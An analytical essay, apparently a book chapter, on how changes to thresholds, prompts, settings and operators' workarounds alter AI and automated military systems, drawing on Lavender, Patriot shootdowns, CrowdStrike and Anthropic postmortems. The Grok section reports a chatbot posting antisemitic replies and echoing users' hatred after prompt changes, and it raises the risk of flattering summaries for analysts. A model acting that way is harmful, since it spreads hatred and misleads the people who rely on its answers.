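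## Changing thresholds, prompts and settings

A trained model produces scores or words, and the software around it controls how they are used. That software compares each score with a threshold, adds standing instructions to each request, limits how long a language model may reason and assigns the work to particular computers. Changing any of these steps can sharply alter the system's behaviour without changing the model's weights. People also tend to test such changes less than new code or a new model. The evidence for this consists of arithmetic, disputed testimony about an Israeli targeting system, and companies' accounts of failures in their commercial products.

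### What a lower threshold costs

Suppose a surveillance system examines 10,000 objects, of which 100 are hostile. It raises an alert for 80 percent of the hostile objects and, wrongly, for 1 percent of the other 9,900. The unit thinks the system is missing too many hostile objects and lowers the alert threshold. The system then detects 90 percent of the hostile objects, but its false-alarm rate rises to 3 percent.

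| | Original threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile objects found | 80 | 90 |
| Hostile objects missed | 20 | 10 |
| False alarms | 99 | 297 |
| All alerts | 179 | 387 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 45% | 23% |
| Share of all objects handled correctly | 98.8% | 96.9% |

The fix halves the number of hostile objects missed. But only ten of the 208 extra alerts are correct, so the unit gets about 20 more false alarms for each extra hostile object it finds. The fix is an improvement only if missing a hostile object is at least 20 times as bad as raising a false alarm. That might be true for a camera that asks a guard to take a look, but it is much less likely for a system whose alerts lead to air strikes. The overall score barely reflects the difference, falling by less than two percentage points.

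False alarms rise so fast because harmless objects are so common. The share of alerts that are correct is

(p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f),

where p is the share of objects that are hostile, d is the detection rate and f is the false-alarm rate. In the example p is 0.01, so even a small f outweighs a large d. If the unit moved to a quieter area with only ten hostile objects in 10,000, the lower threshold would give nine correct alerts and about 300 false ones, and only 3 percent of the alerts would be correct.

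The extra alerts also leave operators less time to check each one. If they have three hours for checking, they can spend a minute on each of the 179 alerts at the original threshold, but only 28 seconds on each of the 387 at the lower one. Suppose they catch nine in ten false alarms when they have a minute, and seven in ten when they have 28 seconds. About ten false alarms would get past them at the original threshold and about 89 at the lower one, a ninefold increase, although the total number of false alarms only triples.

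Changing a threshold is easier to test than any other fix an army can make to a model's output. The model's scores stay the same, so engineers who have saved them and know the right answers can calculate the effect of every possible threshold in seconds. Lowering the threshold can only add alerts and raising it can only remove them, whereas retraining can do both at once. When a change goes untested, it is usually because nobody asked for a test, since there was no new model to evaluate or new code to review. A unit that changes the threshold in a menu may also have no labelled footage to test it on.

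Keeping the same threshold after retraining can also be a mistake. Suppose a retrained model separates tractors from armoured vehicles better than the old one but scores everything slightly higher. A tractor that used to score 0.55 now scores 0.65. With the threshold still at 0.6, the new model raises more false alarms than the old one did, and the unit may blame the retraining when the problem is the threshold.

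### The dispute over Lavender

The best-known allegation about a military threshold concerns Lavender, a system that the Israeli army reportedly used to mark people in Gaza as suspected militants. Yuval Abraham's *‘Lavender’* (2024), an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, relied on six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers, who said the system rated people from 1 to 100 by how likely they were to be militants. In the first weeks of the war that began in October 2023, it marked as many as 37,000 people.

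One officer said this number changed constantly because it depended on how broadly the army defined a Hamas operative. When the army lowered the threshold, Lavender began to pick out police officers and civil defence workers. Another source said the army had used civil defence workers as examples of militants when training the system, which would have raised the ratings of people like them from the start.

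The officers may have been describing two different changes. If the army lowered the rating at which Lavender marked someone, it changed a threshold, and checkers using the old definition would have found more errors. If the army instead widened the definition of an operative, it changed which answers counted as right, so the measured accuracy could have stayed high while the system marked more people who had no part in the fighting.

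Officers also told Abraham that they often spent only about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was male. At that pace, one officer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, while at ten minutes a name it would take more than 6,000 hours. Lowering the threshold makes thorough checking more necessary, but also harder because the list is longer.

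According to the officers, as reported by Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of Lavender's predictions and estimated its accuracy at 90 percent before the army approved its extensive use. Nobody has published the minimum rating used for that sample. If the army later lowered that minimum, the 90 percent figure no longer applied, just as the surveillance system's share of correct alerts fell from 45 to 23 percent.

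The Israeli army (IDF) rejected the allegations in a statement to the Guardian, denying that it used AI to identify militants or predict who might be one. It called the system "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said it was not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, but the statement did not mention thresholds.

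The two accounts contradict each other on whether the software predicted who was a militant. Their descriptions of the analysts' checks are easier to reconcile, because the army described what its directives require and Abraham's sources described what they and their colleagues did. Both could be true if analysts ignored the directives or treated a 20-second look as an examination.

Some later work has made the denial less convincing. The Conversation compared it with a 2021 Israeli account of using machine learning to produce targets. Human Rights Watch (2024) found that four digital tools used by the Israeli military in Gaza, including Lavender, relied on faulty data and inexact approximations. But neither source documents a change of threshold. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, judged that the army probably had a threshold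 for deciding whether a strike was warranted, but cautioned that outsiders could not fully check the reported claims without access to the system.

More recent publications deal mainly with law and responsibility. In *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with the German news site netzpolitik.org, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that concluded Lavender violates international humanitarian law. In *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (2026), Ben Daniel argued that AI let Israel generate targets at unprecedented speed and made mass bombardment look like thousands of legally defensible decisions. The article appeared in +972 Magazine, so it does not independently confirm what the magazine reported in 2024.

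The public record therefore supports the claim that Israeli analysts used software to assemble information on suspected militants. Insiders with direct knowledge allege that the army lowered Lavender's threshold and that the system then marked more people who were not part of the fighting. A lower threshold would be expected to have that effect, but proving the allegation would require the army's records of the settings, when they changed, and the results of checks before and after.

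### Old instructions in Grok

The effects of changing a prompt are harder to predict than those of changing a threshold. Engineers can calculate from saved scores what a threshold of 0.5 would do, but they have to run the model and read its answers to learn what a new sentence in a prompt will do. In July 2025, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, found that a few sentences in a prompt could drastically change how its chatbot Grok behaved.

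*Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the 4 July weekend, xAI told Grok in its published instructions not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. On 8 July, Grok's account on the social network X began posting antisemitic replies and praise for Hitler, some of them unprompted, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". The company paused the replies that evening.

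xAI published an explanation a few days later, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, the company had updated code that prepares requests before they reach Grok. The update unexpectedly added a set of old, abandoned instructions to the prompt, and it stayed live for 16 hours. Engineers then ran ablations, which means removing parts of the prompt to see what each one does, and blamed three passages. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to understand the tone of a post and reflect that in its reply, and the third told it to reply like a human and keep the exchange engaging.

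Two of these instructions look harmless, and many companies would want a chatbot to be engaging and to match a customer's tone. But some of the posts Grok replied to on X were hateful, and the same instructions led it to repeat the hatred. xAI concluded that the passages made Grok put engaging the user ahead of its core values and reinforce any leanings the user had already shown. A reviewer could have approved each sentence without foreseeing the result, which depended on what people posted.

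xAI's explanation may be incomplete. The technology site The Verge noted in *xAI explains the Grok Nazi meltdown* that the lines xAI blamed were not the ones it had added to the prompt a day earlier. The company had therefore changed the instructions twice in quick succession, once deliberately and once by accident, and it has not published the tests that separated the effects of the two changes. Musk's explanation on 9 July was vaguer. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". xAI's account is still useful evidence that code outside a model can change the model's instructions without anyone intending it. Someone who read only the deliberate edits would not have seen the old lines return.

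A similar incident had occurred in May 2025, when Grok inserted claims of "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI blamed an unauthorised modification and promised to publish Grok's prompts. Publishing the intended prompt did not prevent the July failure, because the code was adding other text to it.

A week later, the Pentagon nevertheless named xAI as one of four companies to develop AI for national security, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. In March 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the Pentagon's reported decision to give xAI access to classified systems. Warren (2026) wrote that several federal agencies, including the National Security Agency, had raised concerns about it.

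By then or soon afterwards, US forces were using Grok in the operation against Iran. In June 2026, the US government asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit about the gas turbines that power xAI's data centres. The U.S. Department of Justice's *The United States' Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026) quotes a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer. He said that a government version of Grok, working through the Pentagon's Maven software, had enabled US forces to use "over 2,000 munitions" against 2,000 targets in 96 hours during the operation. The government had a reason to stress Grok's importance, because it was arguing that the country could not do without the model. Air Force Times noted that Stanley did not explain how operators used Grok in combat missions, so it may have proposed targets or only summarised documents about them.

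The Pentagon also made Grok available to ordinary military offices on 31 August, when it added Grok and ChatGPT to GenAI.mil for sensitive but unclassified work (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). NOTUS's *Pentagon Broadens AI Tools to Include ChatGPT and Grok* reported that a Pentagon official, when asked, did not address whether staff may use the portal's tools for targeting, weapons work or decisions on the use of force.

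No public evidence shows that the July 2025 fault affected a military version of Grok. Soldiers don't use Grok to reply to posts on X, and the government version may run with quite different instructions. But the same mechanism would apply in military use. If a supplier prompts a model to match the tone of what it reads, an analyst who writes that a building is surely a command post may get back a confident summary that agrees. This would resemble the flattery of the April 2025 GPT-4o update, and it could begin overnight through a change to code that the analyst's headquarters does not control.

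### A workaround that hid another fault

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published two unusually detailed accounts of changes that made its products worse. Anthropic was reporting on itself, so the accounts may leave things out, but they describe faults that its own tests missed. They are good evidence of how such faults arise but offer little evidence of how common they are, because companies write such reports only about serious failures.

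The first, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, covers three faults from August and September 2025, one of which began with a workaround. A language model writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing one. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at zero the model should always choose the most probable token. In December 2024, Anthropic found that on one type of chip, Google's TPU, the software occasionally dropped the most probable token. Engineers added a workaround for requests with a temperature of zero.

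The cause was rounding. Some steps used 16-bit numbers and others used more precise 32-bit ones, so they could identify different tokens as the most probable. For example, a probability of 0.4012 becomes about 0.4004 in the 16-bit format. If one step sets the threshold at 0.4012 and another compares the rounded value with it, the most probable token falls below the threshold and is discarded. Skeel's account of the Patriot's clock describes a similar mismatch.

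In late August 2025 (Anthropic gives both the 25th and the 26th), the company released rewritten code that fixed the rounding. Engineers believed this removed the root cause, so they also took out the workaround. But the workaround had been hiding a second fault by accident for eight months. To save time, the software used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens, and under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results.

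The approximate method was already faulty before the update, but the fault affected users only afterwards, so for them it was a regression. It was also very hard to reproduce, because the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The result could depend on which operations had run earlier or whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic withdrew the change from one model on 4 September and from another on 12 September, then replaced the approximate method with an exact one.

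The other two faults did not involve the model's weights either. A wrong setting on some servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. A routing error sent some short requests to servers set up for very long documents. The routing error began on 5 August and at first affected 0.8 percent of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work among its servers, and two days later, in the worst hour, the error affected 16 percent of requests. Some users were affected much more than others, because once a user's request had gone to the wrong server, their later requests were likely to go there too.

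Anthropic's tests did not pick up the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Three faults were also causing different symptoms on different machines, so users' complaints contradicted each other and looked like random variation. Anthropic needed weeks to find the faults, even with reports from a user base of millions. A military unit whose model runs on several kinds of hardware would have the same problem and far fewer reports to work from.

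### Three changes to a coding tool

The second account, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, describes three changes made in spring 2026 to the software around Claude, mainly its programming tool, Claude Code. The underlying models did not change. Each change was meant to remove an annoyance, so the three are more like the fixes an army might make than Grok's accident was.

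| Date | Change | Purpose | Side effect | End of the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort cut from high to medium | Stop waits so long that the program seemed frozen | Less capable work | Reversed on 7 April |
| 26 March | Old reasoning cleared after an hour's idleness | Make it cheaper and faster to resume | Claude forgot why it had done things | Corrected on 10 April |
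| 16 April | Prompt line limiting the length of messages | Make a wordy model briefer | Worse programming | Removed on 20 April |

Anthropic knew from tests before it made the first change that medium effort gave slightly worse results but much shorter waits, and it judged the trade worthwhile. Users disagreed. They could have switched back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting easier to see, but most stayed with the default. Soldiers will probably also keep the default, since they have less time to explore menus.

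The second change contained a programming error. The tool should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned after an hour away, but it did so at every step for the rest of the session. Claude therefore kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning available. The error passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and trials by Anthropic's staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been left idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce inside the company. A drone that works well on a twenty-minute test flight may have a similar fault that appears only after hours on standby, as the Patriot's did.

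In the third change, Anthropic told Claude to keep text between its actions to 25 words and its final answers to 100 words unless a task needed more. The company tested this instruction for several weeks, found no regressions and released it. It later removed prompt lines one by one and ran a broader set of tests, one of which showed that the instruction had caused a 3 percent drop in programming performance for both the new model and its predecessor. This may be because the model works out what to do next partly by writing between steps.

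A drop of that size is easy to miss. Suppose a model normally passes 70 percent of 500 test tasks. If two runs are independent, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.9 percentage points, so a real loss of three points is hard to distinguish from chance. Engineers would need nearly 1,900 tasks per run for the loss to reach twice the standard deviation. Comparing results on the same tasks before and after the change reduces the number needed, but a few dozen tasks are still too few to detect such a loss.

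Users noticed the problem before Anthropic did. According to Fortune (2026), several said they had cancelled their subscriptions, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic has since promised to run broad tests on each model whenever it changes Claude Code's system prompt, keep measuring what each line does, and release riskier changes gradually.

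### CrowdStrike's content file

Some organisations have separate rules for code and for the data files it reads, and they usually check the data files less strictly. CrowdStrike, an American security company, had such rules in July 2024 for its program that watches computers for signs of attack. The company released new code in stages, and customers could choose to stay a version or two behind. It sent content files, which tell the program what suspicious behaviour to look for, to all customers at once to protect them quickly against new attacks.

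On 19 July, one of these files required the program to read a 21st item when the code supplied only 20. The program read past the end of its list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's automatic check missed the error because the checker was also written for 21 items, and earlier files had not exposed it because none used the last item. The company withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that about 8.5 million computers had crashed by then. Staff had to repair many of them by hand.

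CrowdStrike's program had a fault that its users would not have noticed until a new file, which only listed things to look for, made it crash. Many military systems depend on similar files, such as the libraries of radar signals that aircraft use to recognise threats. When an enemy changes its radars, armed forces have good reason to update those libraries within hours, so they cannot give every file the months of testing that new code gets. They can still load each new file on a few representative machines first, which would have exposed the CrowdStrike crash within minutes.

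## Changes operators make during operations

Companies and program offices made most of the changes described so far, but soldiers also alter their systems while using them. They switch modes, move thresholds, load other software or connect equipment in ways its makers never planned. They often have good reason to, because they see faults first and may not be able to wait for a repair. But they can rarely test a change, and the developer may never hear of it. The best evidence comes from accidents with older automated systems, and the lessons about crews apply well to AI.

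### How a local fix goes wrong

Suppose a unit's drone, which looks for armoured vehicles, keeps raising alerts for burnt-out wrecks. The artillery crew is short of shells and has already wasted several on wrecks, so the unit focuses almost entirely on stopping these alerts. A technician finds a menu option that hides any object that has not moved for ten minutes. The alerts for wrecks stop, and everyone considers the problem solved. The unit has no footage of working armoured vehicles standing still, so it can't properly test whether the option hides them too. The technician tells the next shift about the option, writes nothing down and moves to another unit a month later.

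The option does no harm while the enemy keeps its vehicles moving. But when the enemy starts parking them under trees to wait in ambush, the software hides them along with the wrecks.

An official update could make this worse. At first, the ten-minute count restarts with every flight, so a parked vehicle still sets off an alert when the drone arrives. The developer then improves the tracker so that it keeps its record of objects from one flight to the next. The software now counts a vehicle that the drone filmed in the evening as motionless all night, and gives no alert in the morning. The developer doesn't see this in testing because the option is off in its own copy. The crew won't suspect the option because nobody there remembers it.

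One option is easy enough to think about, but the possibilities multiply quickly. If a unit can switch ten options on or off independently, the number of configurations is

2^10 = 1,024.

Suppose each option has a one in five chance of being changed in any given unit. The share of units still running the official configuration is then

0.8^10 ≈ 0.107.

A developer who tests an update only on the official configuration has tested what about 11 percent of the units are running.

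Ten on-off options allow 1,024 configurations, most of which would probably work because many options don't affect each other. Testing for faults that depend on just two options takes only six well-chosen configurations, which together cover all four on-off combinations of each of the 45 pairs. But the developer has to know which options units can change, and nobody lists home-made scripts or improvised cables. In 2003, after a Patriot shot down a British jet, commanders tried to make the system safer, but a combination of just two settings may have made the attempt fail.

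### The Patriot and the Tornado

A Patriot crew can choose semi-automatic mode, in which the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, or automatic mode, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how automatic mode became normal. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked on the Patriot since the late 1970s.

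When the Army fielded the system in 1984, it instructed crews not to use automatic mode because the computer handled ambiguous cases poorly. In the 1991 Gulf War, crews switched it on against Scuds, which arrived too fast for people to direct each step. The Army judged the results a success and came to rely on the mode, while reducing its crews' training and experience. Hawley had described the dangers in an unpublished 1992 paper.

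Crews' attention narrowed over the same period. In a briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and that some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the sky had "atrophied".

On the night of 22 March 2003, an RAF Tornado was returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the British inquiry, a Patriot battery's computer classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile when it began its descent. The criteria for such missiles were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Patriot crew sent the electronic query that friendly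 aircraft are supposed to answer, got no reply and fired. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the jet as its path changed, but the US Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

This battery was already relying on a workaround. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached battalion headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. The relay did not give the battery's crew the wider picture of the airspace. According to the inquiry, the missing connections might also have made it harder to obtain the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted identification signal that all coalition aircraft used. The battery could still send encrypted queries, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault that the jet's crew did not know about. A power failure was the most likely cause, and in that case the jet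 might not have answered a Mode 1 query either. The inquiry nevertheless counted the missing codes as a contributory factor.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (DVIDS, 2004) reports that US Central Command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's transponder and found no negligence. The British inquiry agreed that the Patriot crew had followed the rules for self-defence, but it faulted those rules, as well as the classification criteria, training and flight route planning.

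Sources also disagree about how long the crew had. The British inquiry gives about one minute, while *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education website, puts three minutes between the computer's classification of the jet and its destruction. These figures may cover different intervals, since the last one includes the missile's flight. The aviation news site FlightGlobal adds that the operators were newly trained and were monitoring up to 50 tracks. On any of these figures, the crew had little time to question a computer they had learnt to trust.

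Pilots also began to adapt. According to Trench Art, a military newsletter that draws on Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air war, some dropped chaff, manoeuvred hard and called controllers for help when a Patriot radar locked on to them. A day or two after the Tornado's loss, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot radar and destroyed it, without hurting anyone. The Air Force called this an accident, but another F-16 pilot said there was now one fewer radar to target them.

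### The order to bring launchers to ready

Hawley is the main source for what commanders changed after the Tornado shootdown. They apparently wanted a "second look" before any shot, so they had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. The table shows how the two settings interact when the computer reports an incoming missile.

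| Mode | Launchers ready | Launchers on standby |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic | Fires unless somebody stops it | Cannot fire, but fires once a launcher is ready |
| Semi-automatic | Waits for an operator's authorisation | Cannot fire, and still waits for authorisation once a launcher is ready |

On 2 April, by Hawley's account, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later traced this false track to electromagnetic interference. The officer directing the battle from battalion headquarters wanted to prepare for a shot and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." The batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The officer either did not know about the mode or forgot what it implied. Near the end of its flight, the Patriot missile switched to its own seeker, which found a US Navy F/A-18. The missile destroyed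 the jet and killed its pilot.

Other accounts differ. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) made Central Command's summary public. Brookings cites a 2019 report by the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organisation that works for the US Navy. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, published only a short summary of a classified study.

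| Account | What the system had detected | How the launch happened |
|---|---|---|
| Hawley, 2017 | A ballistic missile that did not exist | Launchers in automatic mode fired after the order to make them ready |
| Central Command | The jet, which two batteries and a command centre took for a missile | The command centre ordered two missiles launched |
| Center for Naval Analyses | The jet, identified as a ballistic missile | An operator approved the computer's recommendation without checking it independently |
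| Defense Science Board | An aircraft classified as a ballistic missile | Not explained |

Some of these differences may be only in wording. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. Operators could therefore have seen a false track that a real jet helped produce, and a short summary might say that they mistook the jet for a missile. Central Command's report that two batteries had confirmed each other's detection also fits this explanation, because both could have seen the same false track. Similarly, Hawley calls the order to make launchers ready "tantamount to an order to engage", so investigators might have recorded it as an order to launch.

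Hawley's version, in which nobody approved a shot, is harder to reconcile with an operator having approved a recommendation. Hawley examined the incidents for the Army in 2004, and his team read official inquiry documents and interviewed people involved with the system. But he published this version 14 years after the event, and in his 2007 report he described the F/A-18 itself as misclassified. No other account includes the standby order. The Defense Science Board warned that there was often too little data to establish exactly what had failed.

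If Hawley is right, the standby order contributed to the loss of the F/A-18 because it meant that a routine command to ready the launchers also made them fire, so an officer who wanted only to get ready fired instead. But the previous configuration probably wouldn't have prevented the shot. With launchers ready in automatic mode, the system would have fired at the false missile even sooner unless somebody had stopped it. The standby order was therefore a safeguard that failed, and it also created a new failure mode. Semi-automatic mode would have let commanders check the target again before firing, as they wanted, but it would have been too slow against real ballistic missiles. If the Center for Naval Analyses is right, the standby order may have played no part in the loss.

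Commanders then changed the rules again. According to Hawley, the Air Force forbade Patriot units to fire, even in self-defence, without approval from its own controllers. Trench Art reports that commanders barred fully automatic launcher modes and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted identification signal. Both reports may be true. Requiring approval protected friendly aircraft, but Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to obtain it. Nobody learned how much the new rule would have weakened missile defence, because Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles at areas the Patriots were defending.

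The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, supported by new software, displays and training. That addresses blind trust in a computer, but crews with more control can still make the same kind of mistake. In December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American jets over the Red Sea and hit one, whose crew ejected. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* reports that investigators found the ship's captain had a poor grasp of the situation and his team could not help him regain a clear picture.

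### Improvised changes in Ukraine and in US units

Recent reports describe many cases of troops altering AI systems and drones, but document few resulting accidents. *AI on the Frontline* (Kreps, 2025) uses the term "shadow" adoption for units that take up commercial or open-source AI without going through official channels. A unit might, for example, use a language model to draft intelligence summaries. The paper also describes a US soldier who, with no directive or training to do so, paired a reconnaissance drone with a second drone steered through its onboard camera during an exercise in the Pacific. The pairing improved targeting, but the exercise did not include the jamming that an enemy would probably use.

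Ukrainian brigades run workshops near the front, where technicians replace cameras, change radio frequencies and load new flight software. A workshop may finish in an evening a repair that would take a factory weeks. These quick changes can also leave neighbouring units with drones that look identical but behave differently. If one unit changes its control frequency to escape Russian jamming, friendly jammers in the next sector may still be set to the old frequency list and could block its drones.

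Russian forces load altered software called "1001" onto commercial drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The software removes the manufacturer's restrictions and makes the drones harder to mislead with false satellite signals. In July 2025, its developers reported that hackers had broken into the servers that distributed it and disabled the service, but said that the drone software itself was unaffected. A more serious danger was that the same servers could have sent a harmful version to thousands of drones.

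Ukraine's battlefield management system, Delta, has changed quickly with official approval. Kreps writes that developers updated the live system while units were fighting, and added functions such as automatic target recognition in days instead of the usual months. She reports no accident caused by these updates. This is weak evidence that they were safe, because an army at war has little reason to publicise such an accident and might not trace it to an update.

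The clearest reported harm came from simpler tools. Ukrainian soldiers began coordinating through WhatsApp and Telegram because the apps were convenient. Kreps notes that the messages were encrypted, but the apps leaked data about who was communicating and scattered records among private phones. In September 2024, Ukraine's government banned Telegram on state-issued devices and warned that Russia could use it to follow movements or correct missile strikes. An AI service that soldiers adopt the same way could expose far more, because they would be giving it the contents of their plans.

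American military staff can also build their own AI tools. In March 2026, Google added a feature to GenAI.mil called Agent Designer, which lets staff set up an AI agent by describing its task in ordinary language. A logistics officer might make an agent that sorts requests for spare parts, test it on a dozen requests and then move to another post. Colleagues may keep using it after Google has replaced the underlying model. With the new model, the same prompt may missort urgent requests, and nobody in the office will know how to check. The Pentagon has not published error rates for agents built by its staff, so it is unclear whether such failures happen.

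| Change | Reported result | Feared result |
|---|---|---|
| US soldier pairs two drones | Better targeting in an exercise | Failure under jamming |
| Russian units load "1001" on DJI drones | Hackers interrupt its distribution | Hackers distribute a harmful version |
| Developers update Delta during combat | New functions within days | A fault that appears in the middle of a battle |
| Ukrainian soldiers coordinate by messaging app | Leaked data and scattered records | Russian strikes guided by the leaks |
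| US staff build their own agents | Wider use of AI in offices | Wrong answers after a change of model |

Allied forces can end up with different configurations even if everyone follows the rules. NATO officials told Kreps that member states apply different confidence thresholds and operational rules to their AI systems. In her hypothetical example, two allied teams receive the same surveillance images. One fires as soon as the system recommends it, while the other waits for a person to review the recommendation. The delay wastes fuel and spoils the timing of the strike.

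### Why operators change things, and when it helps

Operators find faults that developers missed, and a workaround can save lives until a proper repair arrives. Restarting the Patriot battery at Dhahran every few hours, for example, would have saved lives. Operators also often improvise because nobody listened to them earlier. It would therefore be unfair to treat these changes mainly as indiscipline.

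American military software has typically followed a "waterfall" process, in which officials set the requirements, contractors build the system, and users try it only near the end. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that this leads to accidents in three ways. Developers produce confusing displays because they don't know how crews work. They also fail to foresee how crews will use the system, so some faults stay hidden. And when users point out a danger, it is too late and too expensive to change the design.

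Hawley told Ding that in user tests, the controls on an early version of the Patriot were so sensitive that "An insect could land on it even and change the settings." The Army fielded them anyway because it had already spent the money.

A missing display may have had much worse consequences aboard the US cruiser Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly measured that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacking jet might. In the mid-1970s, Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA, had urged the company to add an indicator showing how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Jaffe had served on ships with earlier versions of the system. Without the indicator, crews in combat had to work out the change themselves by subtracting altitudes taken at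 different moments.

Poor design can lead to a dangerous workaround, as it did on the destroyer USS John S. McCain. On 21 August 2017, the ship turned suddenly across the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision. The Navy had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens without consulting its own experts on how people use equipment. Sailors often disabled the touch screens to avoid moving the rudder by accident, and they ignored fault warnings they found hard to interpret.

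During sea trials, the captain had not understood some of the automatic functions and had got used to running the navigation system in backup mode. About an hour before the collision, he switched to it again. Backup mode removed safeguards and allowed sailors at different stations to take over the steering. The crew became confused about which station controlled which propeller, and the ship swung to port.

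The captain's workaround was therefore both a response to a bad design and a direct cause of the accident. Ding points out that departing from procedure increased the danger in this case, although some researchers hold that organisations stay safe partly by letting experienced people do so. The Navy dismissed the ship's senior officers and only afterwards surveyed other crews about the navigation system. Those crews overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls. If the Navy had asked before it installed the touch screens, the captain might have had no reason to avoid the normal mode.

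Ding's explanation doesn't exclude others. The McCain's crew was badly short of sleep and had too little training on the system, and the strait was crowded. Better training might have prevented the collision even with poor controls. But training cannot easily make up for a display that leaves out information the crew needs. Several of the faults were also known before the accidents. For example, testers had found that the Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor taught crews about it.

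The evacuation of Kabul in August 2021 shows how early contact with users can help developers repair software quickly. The US Air Force scheduled the flights with planning software from Kessel Run, its own software unit, which develops programs in short cycles with frequent user feedback. The airlift, which carried more than 120,000 people, grew to 2,627 flights. This was more than the software could handle, and the software began to load only intermittently. Within 12 hours, the team had made several repairs, guided by liaison officers in touch with the planners using it.

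These repairs were as hurried as any made at the front, but the developers first tested each change in a separate copy of the system and knew exactly what they had altered. That makes the Kabul mission a better model for fast repair than a distant program office or a technician working alone. But it was a single mission, and it involved scheduling, where a mistake might have sent an aircraft off without a tanker to refuel it. Ding himself doubts that continuous updates suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

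### When an update misleads experienced operators

Operators also change their judgement of when to trust the system, which no configuration file records. Suppose the drone raises 100 alerts a week and 80 are correct. The 20 false alerts all come at dusk, when long shadows make tractors look like armoured vehicles. The operator has learnt this, so she checks every dusk alert carefully and passes the rest straight to the artillery crew. Then the developer delivers a better model, whose alerts are correct 85 times out of 100.

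| Model | Correct alerts | False alerts at dusk, which she catches | False alerts by day, which she passes on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| New, with errors at dusk | 85 | 15 | 0 |
| New, with errors by day | 85 | 0 | 15 |

If the new model's remaining errors still occur at dusk, the operator catches them all. If they occur during the day, the artillery crew receives 15 false targets a week, up from none, even though the model has improved and the operator is as careful as before.

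In 2019, Gagan Bansal, Besmira Nushi and colleagues tested this idea in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* by having online workers play a game with an AI adviser. In each round, a worker could accept the adviser's recommendation or work out the answer without it. Workers lost more by accepting a wrong recommendation than they gained by accepting a right one. The adviser always failed on certain kinds of object, so workers could learn when to ignore it. Halfway through, the researchers replaced the adviser, which was right 80 percent of the time, with one that was right 85 percent of the time.

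Workers' scores improved when the new adviser's errors fell among the kinds of object on which they already distrusted the advice, but when it failed on other kinds, they scored worse than they would have with the old adviser. Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model also gets right. The retrained image model that got 300 of the old model's 9,000 correct answers wrong scores about 96.7 percent. Despite that high score, operators could have a problem if all 300 new errors fell in an area where they had stopped checking. Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on data about criminal reoffending, credit risk and hospital deaths, and found that ordinary retraining did not reliably produce compatible updates.

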